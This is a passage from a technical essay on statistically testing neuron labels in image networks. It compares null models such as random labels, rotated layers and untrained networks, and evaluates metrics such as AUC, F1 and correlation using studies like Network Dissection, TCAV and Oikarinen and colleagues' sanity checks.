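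Three edits are too few for a statistical test. Even if all three lower the activation, the signed-rank test gives a one-sided p-value of 1/8, or 0.125. If five pairs all show a decrease, the p-value is 1/32, or about 0.03. An agent could combine the results of several rounds, but it may change its hypothesis between them. A better procedure would let the agent explore freely, then fix the label and test it on perhaps 30 new pairs.

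MAIA's researchers use a different check for their final labels. For each neuron, they collect 42 picture descriptions based on the labels from MAIA, MILAN and human experts. A language model picks the seven that best match a given label and the seven that match it least. If a neuron responds to both trains and dogs but its label is only "trains", a dog picture suggested by another label may be among the seven poor matches, and the neuron's high activation on it would show that the label is incomplete. This only works if at least one of the other labels mentions dogs.

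### Testing a concept given the others

Editing isn't always possible, and some confounds are hard to remove from a picture. A statistical alternative is to ask whether a concept still matters once the other concepts in the image are known. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, distinguish three null hypotheses:

- The output is independent of the concept. This is the usual kind of test, and rejecting it shows only that the two are related.
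- The output is independent of the concept given all the other concepts on a list. Rejecting this shows that the concept carries information about the output that the others don't.
- For one particular image, adding the concept to a set of the image's other concepts doesn't change the distribution of the output. Rejecting this shows that the concept matters for that image.

A neuron label is a claim about images in general, so the hypothesis about a single image matters less here. Teneggi and Sulam use a classifier's score for "dog" to show why a test should account for the other concepts. The score may be higher for images with a stick only because dogs often appear with sticks. Once we know whether the image shows a tail and paws, knowing about the stick may not help predict the score. Similarly, knowing that an image shows a crosswalk may not help predict a neuron's activation once we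 know that the image shows a road.

Teneggi and Sulam test the outputs of whole classifiers, but the same reasoning works for a single neuron because the test requires only one number per image. Each image gets a score for every concept, for example from CLIP. The researcher replaces each image's crosswalk score with one drawn at random from those typical of images with the same scores for the other concepts, such as road and car. If the crosswalk score adds no information about the neuron's activation beyond the other scores, the activations fit the replacement scores as well as the real ones.

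To decide whether the real scores fit better, Teneggi and Sulam use a betting game instead of a p-value. An imaginary player starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each new image that the real data will differ from the replacement in the way that earlier images suggest. After image t, the wealth is

K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + v·κ),

where v is the share of wealth that the player bets and κ is the payoff, between −1 and 1. If the null hypothesis is true, the game is fair and the expected wealth stays at 1. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20, so reaching 20 rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level.

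For example, a player who bets half of the wealth each time and always gets a payoff of 0.4 multiplies the wealth by 1.2 per image and passes 20 after 17 images. Real payoffs vary, so it usually takes longer. The researcher can check the wealth after every image and stop as soon as it reaches 20. Running an ordinary Mann–Whitney test after every image, and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05, would produce far too many false positives. The researcher can also rank concepts by the number of images they need, because important concepts reach the threshold sooner.

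The test has several limits when applied to neuron labels. It only accounts for concepts on the list, which Teneggi and Sulam keep to about 20, so "crosswalk" could pass because nobody listed "asphalt". It also requires a good estimate of which crosswalk scores are typical given the scores for the other concepts. And it detects any dependence, even when the neuron responds less to crosswalks, so the researcher must check the direction separately.

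A correct label can fail the test. If the list contains both "crosswalk" and "zebra crossing", each adds almost no information once the other is known, so a neuron that detects crosswalks perfectly could fail for both. The same happens if crosswalks and roads nearly always appear together in the collection, because the replacement scores will be almost identical to the real ones. Adding edited images of roads without crosswalks could help in that case, but more images of the same kind won't help much.

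## Random labels, random directions and untrained networks

The null hypothesis of the Mann–Whitney test is that a concept makes no difference to a neuron's activations. This is almost never exactly true, even for quantities that nobody would call concept detectors. For example, photographs of snowy mountains are brighter than most and photographs of caves are darker, so an image's average brightness has an AUC above 0.5 for "snowy mountain" and below 0.5 for "cave". The amount of fine texture or the height of the horizon would separate other concepts. A neuron that partly follows one of these properties will separate many concepts a little, and a test with enough images will detect these small differences.

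Suppose a neuron's true AUCs for many concepts are spread around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the concepts made no difference to its activations, one in forty would pass the test that Sen Sarma and colleagues used. With this spread, about 14% would pass with 20 target and 1,260 non-target images, 40% with 1,000 images in each group, and 45% with 5,000 in each. The share approaches half as the number of images in both groups grows.

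A stricter test compares the neuron with a null model, which is a label, direction or network known to carry no learned concept. If the null model's AUCs are about as high as the neuron's, the neuron's result is unremarkable, however small its p-value.

### Random labels

The simplest null model labels the neuron with a real concept picked at random. Using a random group of photographs instead would be no stricter than testing the usual null hypothesis, because picking such a group is the same as shuffling the images between the two groups. Photographs of a real concept such as teapots share colours, shapes and backgrounds, so a neuron's AUC for "teapot" can be far from 0.5 even if the neuron doesn't detect teapots.

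When Kopf and colleagues gave output neurons random class labels, the AUCs had a standard deviation of more than 0.2. With that spread, 3 or 4% of random labels would reach 0.89, the AUC of the ADE20K crosswalk neuron. That neuron's Mann–Whitney p-value is far below one in a billion. The comparison is rough because the networks and images differ, but it suggests that the evidence for the crosswalk label is much weaker than the p-value implies.

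### Random concepts in TCAV

Random groups of photographs are a useful control for methods that construct something from images, because these methods will produce a result from any images. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced one such method, TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which measures how much a concept such as "striped" matters to a network's score for a class such as "zebra".

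TCAV works with directions in a layer instead of single neurons. A direction assigns a weight to each neuron, and an image's value along the direction is the weighted sum of its activations. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. The method has four steps:

1. Record the layer's activations on images of striped things and on random images.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. Its weights form the concept vector v.
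3. For each zebra image, calculate how the zebra score h would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction v. This is S = ∇h · v, where ∇h lists how sensitive the zebra score is to each activation.
4. Calculate the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

The classifier produces a vector even if both groups are random, and the resulting score can be extreme. In the layer just before the class scores, for example, the zebra score is a weighted sum of the activations, so a step in any direction changes it by the same amount for every image. Every direction therefore has a TCAV score of exactly 0 or 1, and about half of random directions score 1.

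To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues train the concept vector typically 500 times, each with a different batch of random images. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, and apply a Bonferroni correction for two tests. This removed a spurious result in one layer of GoogLeNet, where "dotted" had a high score for zebras. Among the vectors that passed, "striped" was always the most important texture.

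A correction for two tests is small when the researchers ran 30 for the class "golf ball", comparing three textures in ten layers. A more serious problem is that the concept images stay the same in all 500 runs. Thirty photographs picked at random will have something in common, such as slightly more green than average. If a researcher used them as the concept in every run, the vectors would all point in roughly the same direction, and the average score could differ reliably from 0.5.

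*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a later version of the test, which also builds vectors from pairs of random image groups. The researchers train 30 vectors per concept and use Welch's t-test to compare the concept's average score with that of the random vectors. They report that the random average is often very close to 0.5. This is expected because swapping the two random groups reverses the vector, which turns a score of 0.8 into 0.2.

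But comparing two averages ignores how widely the random scores vary. Suppose a concept's 30 scores average 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 30 random scores average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Welch's test gives a p-value of about 0.001. Yet if the random scores are roughly normal, about a quarter of random vectors score 0.7 or more. To find out whether the concept is unusual, the researcher has to compare its score with the whole distribution of random scores.

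*Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021) similarly criticises TCAV's t-test for underestimating the variance of the null distribution. The researchers replace it with a permutation test that shuffles which images count as examples of the concept and trains a new vector each time. With a Bonferroni correction, this test gave no false positives for the concepts they tried. They use 500 shuffles, so the p-value can't be smaller than 1/501, which is low enough to correct for 25 tests but not 26.

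According to *α-TCAV* (2026), practitioners increasingly report TCAV scores in high-stakes or regulated settings. But *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) warns that the results can change between runs because the concept activation vector depends on the random images.

### Random directions in Network Dissection

Labelling a single neuron implies that the neuron is special, but any weighted sum of its layer's neurons might match some concept equally well. Earlier researchers had reported "no distinction between individual high level units and random linear combinations" of them. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this claim on the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition version of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

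The layer has 256 units, and each produces a map. The researchers replaced the units with 256 random mixtures of them. At each map position, they multiplied the list of 256 activations by a random orthogonal matrix Q, which rotates the list without changing lengths or angles. Multiplying by the transpose of Q restores the original activations, so a network that does this before its next layer gives exactly the same answers as the original network.

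They then counted how many of 1,197 concepts the units matched before and after the rotation. As in the group's later work, they measured a match by how much the regions where a unit was most active, here the top 0.5%, overlapped with the outlined concept. The overlap score is the area the unit's regions and the concept share, divided by the total area they cover. A unit counted as a detector of its best-matching concept if this score was above 0.04.

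The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts than the original. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the work, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects. Both lost many of their detectors. The paper also reports retraining the later layers with and without the rotation. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7% with the rotation and to 51.9% without it, so the rotated activations were about as useful for classification as the original ones.

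The result shows that neurons don't match concepts only because every direction in the layer does. It also shows that the hypothesis of no relationship between a unit's regions and a concept's outlines is easy to reject. Under that hypothesis, the expected overlap is at most about 0.005, however large the concept. The threshold of 0.04 is eight times as high, yet the random mixtures still matched a fifth as many concepts as the original units.

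These mixtures still contain learned content because they combine trained units. The squares of a mixture's 256 weights add up to 1, and the largest weight is typically about 0.19, so a single unit typically contributes no more than about 4% of that total. But several units that respond to the sky, for example, may happen to have weights of the same sign. Rotation therefore can't show how much of a response comes from training.

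Copies of the network saved during training give some evidence on that question. Zhou and colleagues found that detectors for objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps, when the network had processed roughly 2.6 million images. One unit matched "snowy mountain" earlier, at step 2,446.

### Face-selective units in untrained networks

Baek, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, found that some units in untrained networks respond selectively to faces. Their question came from neuroscience, where researchers disagree about whether the monkey neurons that respond mainly to faces need visual experience to develop. Baek and colleagues gave AlexNet random weights and showed it greyscale pictures of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, using 200 of each to find selective units.

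They called a unit face-selective if it responded more to faces than to each non-face class, with a p-value below 0.001 in a two-sided Mann–Whitney test and no correction for multiple tests. In the last convolutional layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units (0.58%) met this criterion, with a standard deviation of 63 across 100 random networks. The share was 0.008% in the first layer and grew from layer to layer.

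The researchers count each of the 13 × 13 positions in a map as a separate unit, so this share of units can't be compared directly with the share of pooled neurons that have a confirmed label.

The missing correction doesn't explain the result. If the classes made no difference, a single comparison would produce about 22 false positives in the expected direction among 43,264 units, but the expected number of units passing the comparison with every class would be far below one. The criterion is lenient in another way, however, because with 200 images per class, a unit can pass with an AUC of only about 0.60 against each class.

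The researchers used several controls to test whether simple image properties explain the response:

- They matched the classes for brightness, contrast, size and position, and put every object on a scrambled background.
- They compared faces with scrambled faces, whose patches they had rearranged, and with "texforms", which keep the texture of a face but lose its overall shape. The published effect sizes correspond to AUCs of 0.88 and 0.83 for the original faces.
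- They turned the faces upside down, which lowered the responses although the pixels were the same.
- They tested four new sets of faces. The effect sizes correspond to AUCs of at least 0.73 compared with non-face images.

The results on new faces are the best evidence that the response is real. The comparison with scrambled faces apparently reuses the images used to select the units, so the AUC of 0.88 is probably too high.

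Baek and colleagues conclude that the units respond to whole faces and not to their parts, but the controls don't rule out a simpler explanation. A face seen from the front is a light oval with two dark patches in the upper half. Scrambling the face destroys this pattern, and turning it upside down moves the patches to the lower half. A unit that responds to the pattern would therefore pass every control on the list. Pictures of other things with the same arrangement, such as some electrical sockets, would be a harder test.

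Some of the researchers' own results fit this explanation. They tested 1,000 ImageNet classes and found selective units for only 39, including the gazania, a daisy-like flower. Classes whose images caused similar activations, distinct from those of other classes, tended to have more selective units (correlation 0.59). Baek and colleagues attribute this to the objects' simple shapes. Faces weren't the most common preference in one analysis, which found 772 units selective for horns, 465 for faces and only seven for hands.

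These results are consistent with the finding that object detectors appear only after thousands of training steps, because Baek and colleagues use a weaker test. They require only a reliable difference between a few carefully matched classes, while Network Dissection requires a unit's strongest activations to overlap with the outlines of a concept across a large and varied collection of images.

The choice of null model could also affect the number of selective units. In an earlier conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly permuted AlexNet's weights instead of drawing new ones. Permuting a trained network's weights keeps their values, including a few unusually large ones, but destroys their arrangement.

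### A response can be real without being learned

Face-selective units in an untrained network respond more to faces, even faces that were not used to select them, so they are not false positives. A classifier trained on the activations of the 465 face-selective units detected faces about as well as one trained on all 43,264 units. If a label is a claim about which images activate a neuron, then "face" can be a correct, if imprecise, label for an untrained unit.

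Comparing a neuron with those in an untrained network therefore can't show that its label is wrong. It can cast doubt on a further claim that people often attach to the label, that the network learned to detect the concept. That claim matters to someone who wants to know what a network learned from its training images, but not to someone who only wants to predict a neuron's activations.

Counting selective units isn't a reliable way to tell how training affects detection. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet with an added class of faces and found fewer face-selective units than in the untrained network, but the remaining units were more selective and face detection improved. After training on images without recognisable faces, selectivity and detection both got worse. If the researchers had compared only the number of units, they might have concluded that training on faces makes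 a network worse at detecting them.

### The dead-salmon argument

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that all claims about the inside of a network need controls of this kind. A correction for multiple tests would have removed the dead salmon's apparent brain activity. The researchers are more concerned about effects that are much larger than chance but no larger than in a random network, because such a correction does not remove them.

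Their examples come from language models. In one, they trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT. They repeated this with 100 randomly initialised copies of BERT. Probes on every layer of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. In a second task, identifying parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies.

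Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the words that enter the model, and random layers pass it on, so the researchers don't conclude that the other layers lack this information. Similarly, a photograph of a crosswalk contains everything needed to recognise a crosswalk, and a random layer preserves some of it. Training accounts for the difference between the trained network and the random ones.

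The researchers also reply to people who blame these failures on particular methods and expect better methods to fix them, pointing out that many of the fixes proposed so far, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical controls. They agree with those who would judge an explanation by its usefulness for a practical task, but warn that a benchmark of usefulness can also mislead if nobody checks how well a random network would do. They exempt exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

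The first reply is more convincing for probes than for neuron labels. Choosing better comparison images, for example, can correct a neuron's label in a way that comparison with a random network cannot. The researchers themselves call passing such a test a low bar, since several incompatible explanations may all do better than a random network. "Crosswalk" and "road", for instance, could both pass the test as labels for the same neuron.

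Two studies from 2026 apply random baselines to vision models, but they randomise a sparse autoencoder and leave the vision network trained. A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any image. Researchers label these features in much the same way as neurons.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained autoencoders with random ones on four layers of CLIP. The researchers judged the features by eye, without a test, from images that activated each one to different degrees. Some trained features in two of the layers had a clearer meaning, but many in the other two were ambiguous, and the difference from the random features was "not always sharp". CLIP itself was trained, so the random autoencoders are a control more like the rotation in Network Dissection than like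 an untrained network.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) applies several interpretability scores to trained autoencoders, an untrained one and random activations. Two scores were clearly lower without training, and two others barely changed. A fifth was higher for the untrained autoencoder than for the trained ones, so a high value on that score is not evidence that an autoencoder has learned concepts.

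### Reporting an AUC against a null model

The right null model depends on the claim being tested. The AUC suits these comparisons because random weights can make activations much larger or smaller overall, which would distort a difference in averages but not an AUC.

| Claim | Null model | AUC to calculate for each draw |
|---|---|---|
| The label fits the neuron better than most labels would | Other real concepts, picked at random | The neuron's AUC for that concept |
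| Single neurons match the concept better than mixtures do | Random rotations of the layer | The highest AUC for the label among the rotated units |
| The response comes from training | Untrained networks of the same design | The highest AUC for the label among the layer's neurons |
| The response comes from training the later layers | The trained network with only its later layers randomised | The highest AUC for the label among the layer's neurons |

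The last three rows use the highest AUC because no neuron in an untrained or rotated layer corresponds to neuron 1 in the original. The researcher should therefore compare the best crosswalk neuron in the trained layer with the best one in each null layer. If a program chose the label from a long list, the researcher should run the same program on each null network and test its labels on held-out images too, so that the trained network isn't the only one whose label was chosen by a search.

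With average pooling, the researcher can rotate the layer before or after pooling the maps, but with maximum pooling they have to rotate the maps first.

The researcher can calculate the p-value as in a permutation test, with draws from the null model instead of shuffles, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends. If k of B draws have an AUC at least as high as the real one, then

p = (1 + k)/(B + 1).

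With 20 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048. A Bonferroni correction for 20 labels requires a p-value of 0.0025 or less, and therefore at least 399 draws. These take relatively little compute, because each untrained network only has to process the test images once.

Suppose a researcher compares the crosswalk neuron, which has an AUC of 0.89, with the best crosswalk neuron in each of 99 untrained networks. The median AUC of those 99 neurons is 0.72. Ninety-five are below 0.80, and one reaches 0.89, so the p-value is (1 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.02. A good report would give the AUC of 0.89 with its confidence interval, the median and 95th percentile of the null AUCs, the p-value and the type of null model. Readers could then see that the neuron's AUC is 0.17 above that of a typical untrained network, as well as 0.39 above 0.5.

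If half of the untrained networks had reached 0.89, the neuron would still separate crosswalks from the comparison images just as well. The researcher could keep the label, but the AUC would not be evidence that the neuron's response to crosswalks came from training.

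## Do the scores reject labels known to be wrong?

A high score is good evidence for a label only if wrong labels score lower. Nearly right labels, such as "dog" for a neuron that responds only to poodles, are the hardest to reject. One group of researchers studied this by applying several scores to the same neurons. Another damaged correct labels and checked whether the scores fell.

### The dispute over "object detectors"

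Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, reported that a network trained only to recognise scenes also develops neurons that detect objects. They looked at the 60 images that activated a neuron most, and counted the neuron as an object detector if people described more than 75% of those images in the same way, for example as lamps.

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this claim, mainly on AlexNet. They used the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that the network classified correctly and examined 5,210 neurons in its last three hidden layers. Their measures included:

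- **Top-60 precision:** the share of the neuron's 60 most activating images that belong to the same class.
- **Class selectivity:** (a − b)/(a + b), where a is the average activation for the class with the highest average and b is the average for all other images.
- **Recall at perfect precision:** the share of a class's images that activate the neuron more than any image from another class does. Recall is another name for the hit rate.
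- **Maximum informedness:** the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, for the class and threshold where this difference is largest.

Many neurons appear highly selective by the first two measures. In the last hidden layer, 14 of the 2,239 neurons examined had a top-60 precision above 0.9, and 1,487 had a class selectivity above 0.9. But recall at perfect precision never exceeded 0.08. The neuron that reached 0.08 has a top-60 precision of 0.97 for Monarch butterflies, yet 92% of the Monarch images activate it less than at least one image of something else does.

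Another Monarch neuron shows how the measures can disagree so much. Monarchs make up 59 of its top 60 images, and its class selectivity of 0.92 means its average activation is 24 times as high for Monarchs as for other images. But those 59 are only 5% of the collection's 1,241 Monarch images, and 72 Monarch images don't activate the neuron at all.

Lowering the threshold includes more Monarchs but also far more images of other things, because there are 580 other images for every Monarch. The neuron with the highest informedness, 0.91, also responds to Monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold show something else. That figure is slightly too high. With an informedness of 0.91, at most 9% of the other images can be above the threshold, so they can make up at most about 98% of the images there. The neuron's AUC for Monarchs must be at least 0.91,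 so a neuron can have a high AUC even if nearly all the images above its best threshold lack the labelled concept.

Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks have no object detectors in their hidden layers, but acknowledge that this depends on how selective a detector has to be. Their results don't contradict the weaker claim that a neuron tends to activate more on images of Monarchs than on other images. They tried only ImageNet's class names as labels. The neurons may respond to something more common in Monarchs than in other classes, such as an orange and black pattern, and a label for that might score much better.

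The researchers also examined three neurons in newer networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16, that had the highest overlap scores for "bus". None reached a top-60 precision of 0.75, and one had a precision of zero. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one class, so a street photograph labelled "traffic light" counts as an error for a bus neuron even if it shows a bus.

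### What people see in a neuron's preferred images

Gale and colleagues also asked people to judge images made by activation maximisation, a method that adjusts a generated image until it activates a chosen neuron strongly. Each neuron had a panel of 100 such images. Five or six people looked at each panel and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was.

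| AlexNet layer | "Yes" answers | Neurons with at least 80% "yes" | Of these, named object matches the most activating photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional layer | 21.7% | 4.3% | 34.1% |
| First fully connected layer | 21.0% | 3.1% | 23.3% |
| Output layer | 71.2% | 59.3% | 95.4% |

Even when people agreed on an object in the images for a hidden neuron, that object usually didn't match the class of the photograph that activated the neuron most. For one neuron, everyone saw dogs and the top photograph showed a flat-coated retriever, but the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

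This method misses some neurons that have a meaning. All the output neurons have a known meaning, but only 59% passed the 80% criterion. The hidden neurons did far worse, partly because people were told to answer "no" if the images shared only a colour, shape or texture. A neuron that responds to stripes would count as uninterpretable.

AlexNet dates from 2012, but newer work has found a similar difference between the highest activations and the rest. *SuperActivators* (Goldberg, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that activations along concept vectors, which TCAV also uses, are noisy and inconsistent, with a reliable signal only in the tail of the distribution.

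### One framework for all the scores

Oikarinen and colleagues show in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that most ways of testing a label use a metric to compare two lists of numbers and produce a score. The first list has the neuron's activation for each image. The second has a 1 for each image that fits the label and a 0 for each that doesn't, or a probability in between. The second list can come from existing annotations, human raters, another model or the prompts given to an image generator.

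The framework covers 18 metrics and evaluations from 19 studies. For example, asking people whether a neuron's top images match its label measures precision among the highest activations. Oikarinen and colleagues call this "recall" and call the hit rate "precision" because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation. For the same reason, they list the usual AUC as "inverse AUC" in their tables.

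### Poodles, dogs and animals

Suppose a collection of 10,000 images includes 1,000 animals. Of these, 100 are dogs, 50 of the dogs are poodles, and 25 of the poodles are toy poodles. A neuron has the same positive activation for every poodle and zero for everything else, so the correct label is "poodle".

The label "dog" has a precision of 1, since every image that activates the neuron shows a dog. Its recall is 0.5, since half of the dogs activate the neuron. The F1 score combines the two measures and is high only if both are high:

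F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall) = 2 × 1 × 0.5/1.5 = 0.67.

To calculate the AUC for "dog", we compare dog images with all other images. The 50 poodles activate the neuron more than any non-dog image does, and the other 50 dogs tie with all the non-dog images, so the AUC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The table also gives the correlation between the activations and the label, which is 1 if they match perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

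| Label | Images that fit | AUC | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| toy poodle | 25 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| poodle | 50 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 100 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| animal | 1,000 | 0.525 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.21 |

All four labels easily pass a Mann–Whitney test. Even "animal" has a z-score of 21 after correcting for ties. If the neuron's 50 active images were drawn at random from the collection, the chance that all of them showed animals would be less than 10⁻⁵⁰.

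Precision can't separate "poodle" from "dog" or "animal", and recall can't separate it from "toy poodle". The AUC is clearly lower for the two broad labels but almost perfect for "toy poodle". With a real neuron, chance could easily reverse the 0.001 difference between "poodle" and "toy poodle", so a search for the highest AUC might well return "toy poodle". In the table, only F1 and correlation are clearly higher for "poodle" than for every other label.

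### Removing and adding annotations at random

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this idea into two checks. In the missing labels test, each image that fits the correct label has a 50% chance of losing its annotation, which makes the label too narrow. In the extra labels test, other images, chosen at random, receive the annotation until about twice as many images have it, which makes the label too broad. A sound metric should give both altered labels a lower score than the correct one.

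The researchers scaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how many neurons' scores fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed only if more than 90% of neurons' scores fell by that much in both tests. The same rule applied to real neurons from image and language models and to ideal neurons, whose activations match a concept exactly. The table gives the results for real neurons.

| Metric | Score fell after removing annotations | Score fell after adding annotations | Overall result |
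|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0.0% | Fails |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% | Fails |
| AUC | 52.8% | 99.99% | Fails |
| Difference in average activation | 59.8% | 99.3% | Fails |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | Fails |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Overlap (intersection over union) | 93.6% | 99.8% | Passes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Passes |

The researchers repeated the extra labels test with real broader categories, because random changes to annotations may seem unlike the mistakes that labelling methods make. The results were essentially the same. The researchers consider passing both tests necessary but not sufficient for a reliable metric.

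They also compared the metrics on neurons whose meaning is known, such as output neurons. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0. Correlation did best at 0.88, followed by the closely related cosine similarity at 0.87, F1 at 0.81, AUC at 0.76, the difference in averages at 0.70 and precision at 0.67.

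### Why rare concepts make the difference

As with INVERT, the AUC favours narrow labels because there are so many non-target images. Suppose a label fits a share p of all images and the neuron activates equally on exactly those images. After half of the annotations are removed, the images that lost theirs count as non-target images. They make up a share (p/2)/(1 − p/2) of that group, and each target image ties with them instead of winning. The AUC therefore falls from 1 by half of this share, which is

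p/(4 − 2p).

If the concept appears in 10% of images, the AUC falls by 0.026. If it appears in 0.1% of images, as a single ImageNet class does, the AUC falls by only 0.00025, which is too little to count in the missing labels test. The difference in average activation has the same problem. But F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 however rare the concept is, because half of the images that activate the neuron no longer fit the label.

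Adding annotations has a much larger effect on the AUC. Half of the target images now have an activation of zero and tie with the non-target images, so the AUC falls to 0.75 for both rare and common concepts. A high AUC is therefore good evidence that a label isn't much too broad, but it provides little evidence about whether the label is too narrow.

This also affects tests with generated images, such as CoSy, because some of the real photographs in the control group may show the concept without being annotated for it. The AUC works here because a few missing annotations barely change it, but for the same reason it can't reveal a label that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring recall on generated images and precision on existing ones, then combining the two into an F1 score.

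The choice of images can also make a good metric unreliable. Some evaluations draw half of their images from those that activate the neuron most and the other half at random. With this sampling, correlation fell for only 60% of neurons in the extra labels test, compared with 99.9% under uniform sampling. Oversampling the highest activations makes correlation behave more like precision.

Unlike the AUC, F1 depends on how common the concept is in the test images. The ADE20K crosswalk neuron activates on 43 of 47 crosswalk images and about 193 of 666 others. If any activation above zero counts as active, its F1 score is 2 × 43/(47 + 236) = 0.30. With equally many crosswalk and other images and the same two activation rates, F1 would be 0.83, while the AUC would still be about 0.89. F1 is useful for comparing labels on one collection with a realistic mix of images, but F1 scores from different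 collections aren't comparable.

### Asking people about more than the top images

People can judge labels that no existing annotations cover, but researchers usually show them only the images that activate a neuron most. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) instead used human ratings to estimate the correlation between a neuron's label and its activations across all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

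Having people rate every image would cost about $600 per label. A small random sample would be cheaper, but it might contain no images of a rare concept. The researchers therefore used importance sampling, which favours images likely to affect the correlation most. They identified these images by combining each image's activation with an estimate from SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. They chose four fifths of the sample this way and drew the rest uniformly at random. They then weighted each rating to correct for the uneven sampling, so an image that was ten times as likely to be chosen as in a uniform sample counts a tenth as much. Importance sampling reduced the number of images needed by a factor of about 13.

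Rating errors are a bigger problem for rare concepts. In a trial with known ImageNet labels, raters were wrong about 23% of the time. If that rate applied to all 50,000 images and only 50 showed the concept, one rater would correctly mark about 38 of those 50 as showing it, but would also wrongly mark about 11,500 others.

The researchers used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings, starting from an estimate of how likely the concept is to appear in the image. For the main results, SigLIP provided this estimate for each image. Suppose the estimate is 5% and raters are wrong 23% of the time. If two of three raters say the concept is present, the probability rises to only 15%, although a majority vote would count the image as showing the concept. If all three say so, it rises to 66%. This method reduced the number of ratings needed per image by a factor of about three.

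The full study tested five labelling methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. For each label, three people rated each of 180 images, and the ratings for all 1,000 labels cost $2,160. The researchers estimate that reaching the same accuracy with uniform sampling and majority votes would have cost about $90,000.

Linear Explanations, which fits labels to the whole range of activations, had the highest average correlations, with 0.18 on ResNet-50 and 0.25 on ViT-B/16. CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect averaged between 0.09 and 0.16. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which are both based on language models, did no better overall than the simpler methods. The researchers think these two methods produce labels that are too specific because they focus on the highest activations, and that the quality of their labels varies more from neuron to neuron.

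Linear Explanations' lead is less certain than it looks from these averages. The tested version chooses its labels with SigLIP, which the researchers also used in selecting the images and interpreting the ratings. When they gave every image the same starting probability instead, Linear Explanations still had the highest average on both networks, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer significant on either (p-values of 0.06 and 0.43).

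Even the best averages are low. In the poodle example, the label "animal" had a correlation of 0.21. Rating errors can lower a good label's correlation, and a yes-or-no label can't account for differences in activation among the images that fit it. A single concept also can't fully describe a neuron that responds to several. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, also allowed Linear Explanations to combine concepts, such as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". With SigLIP in place of human raters, the method's average correlation on ResNet-50 rose from 0.24 with one concept to 0.38 with about five. On ViT-B/16, where the combined labels had about two concepts, it rose from 0.30 to 0.35.
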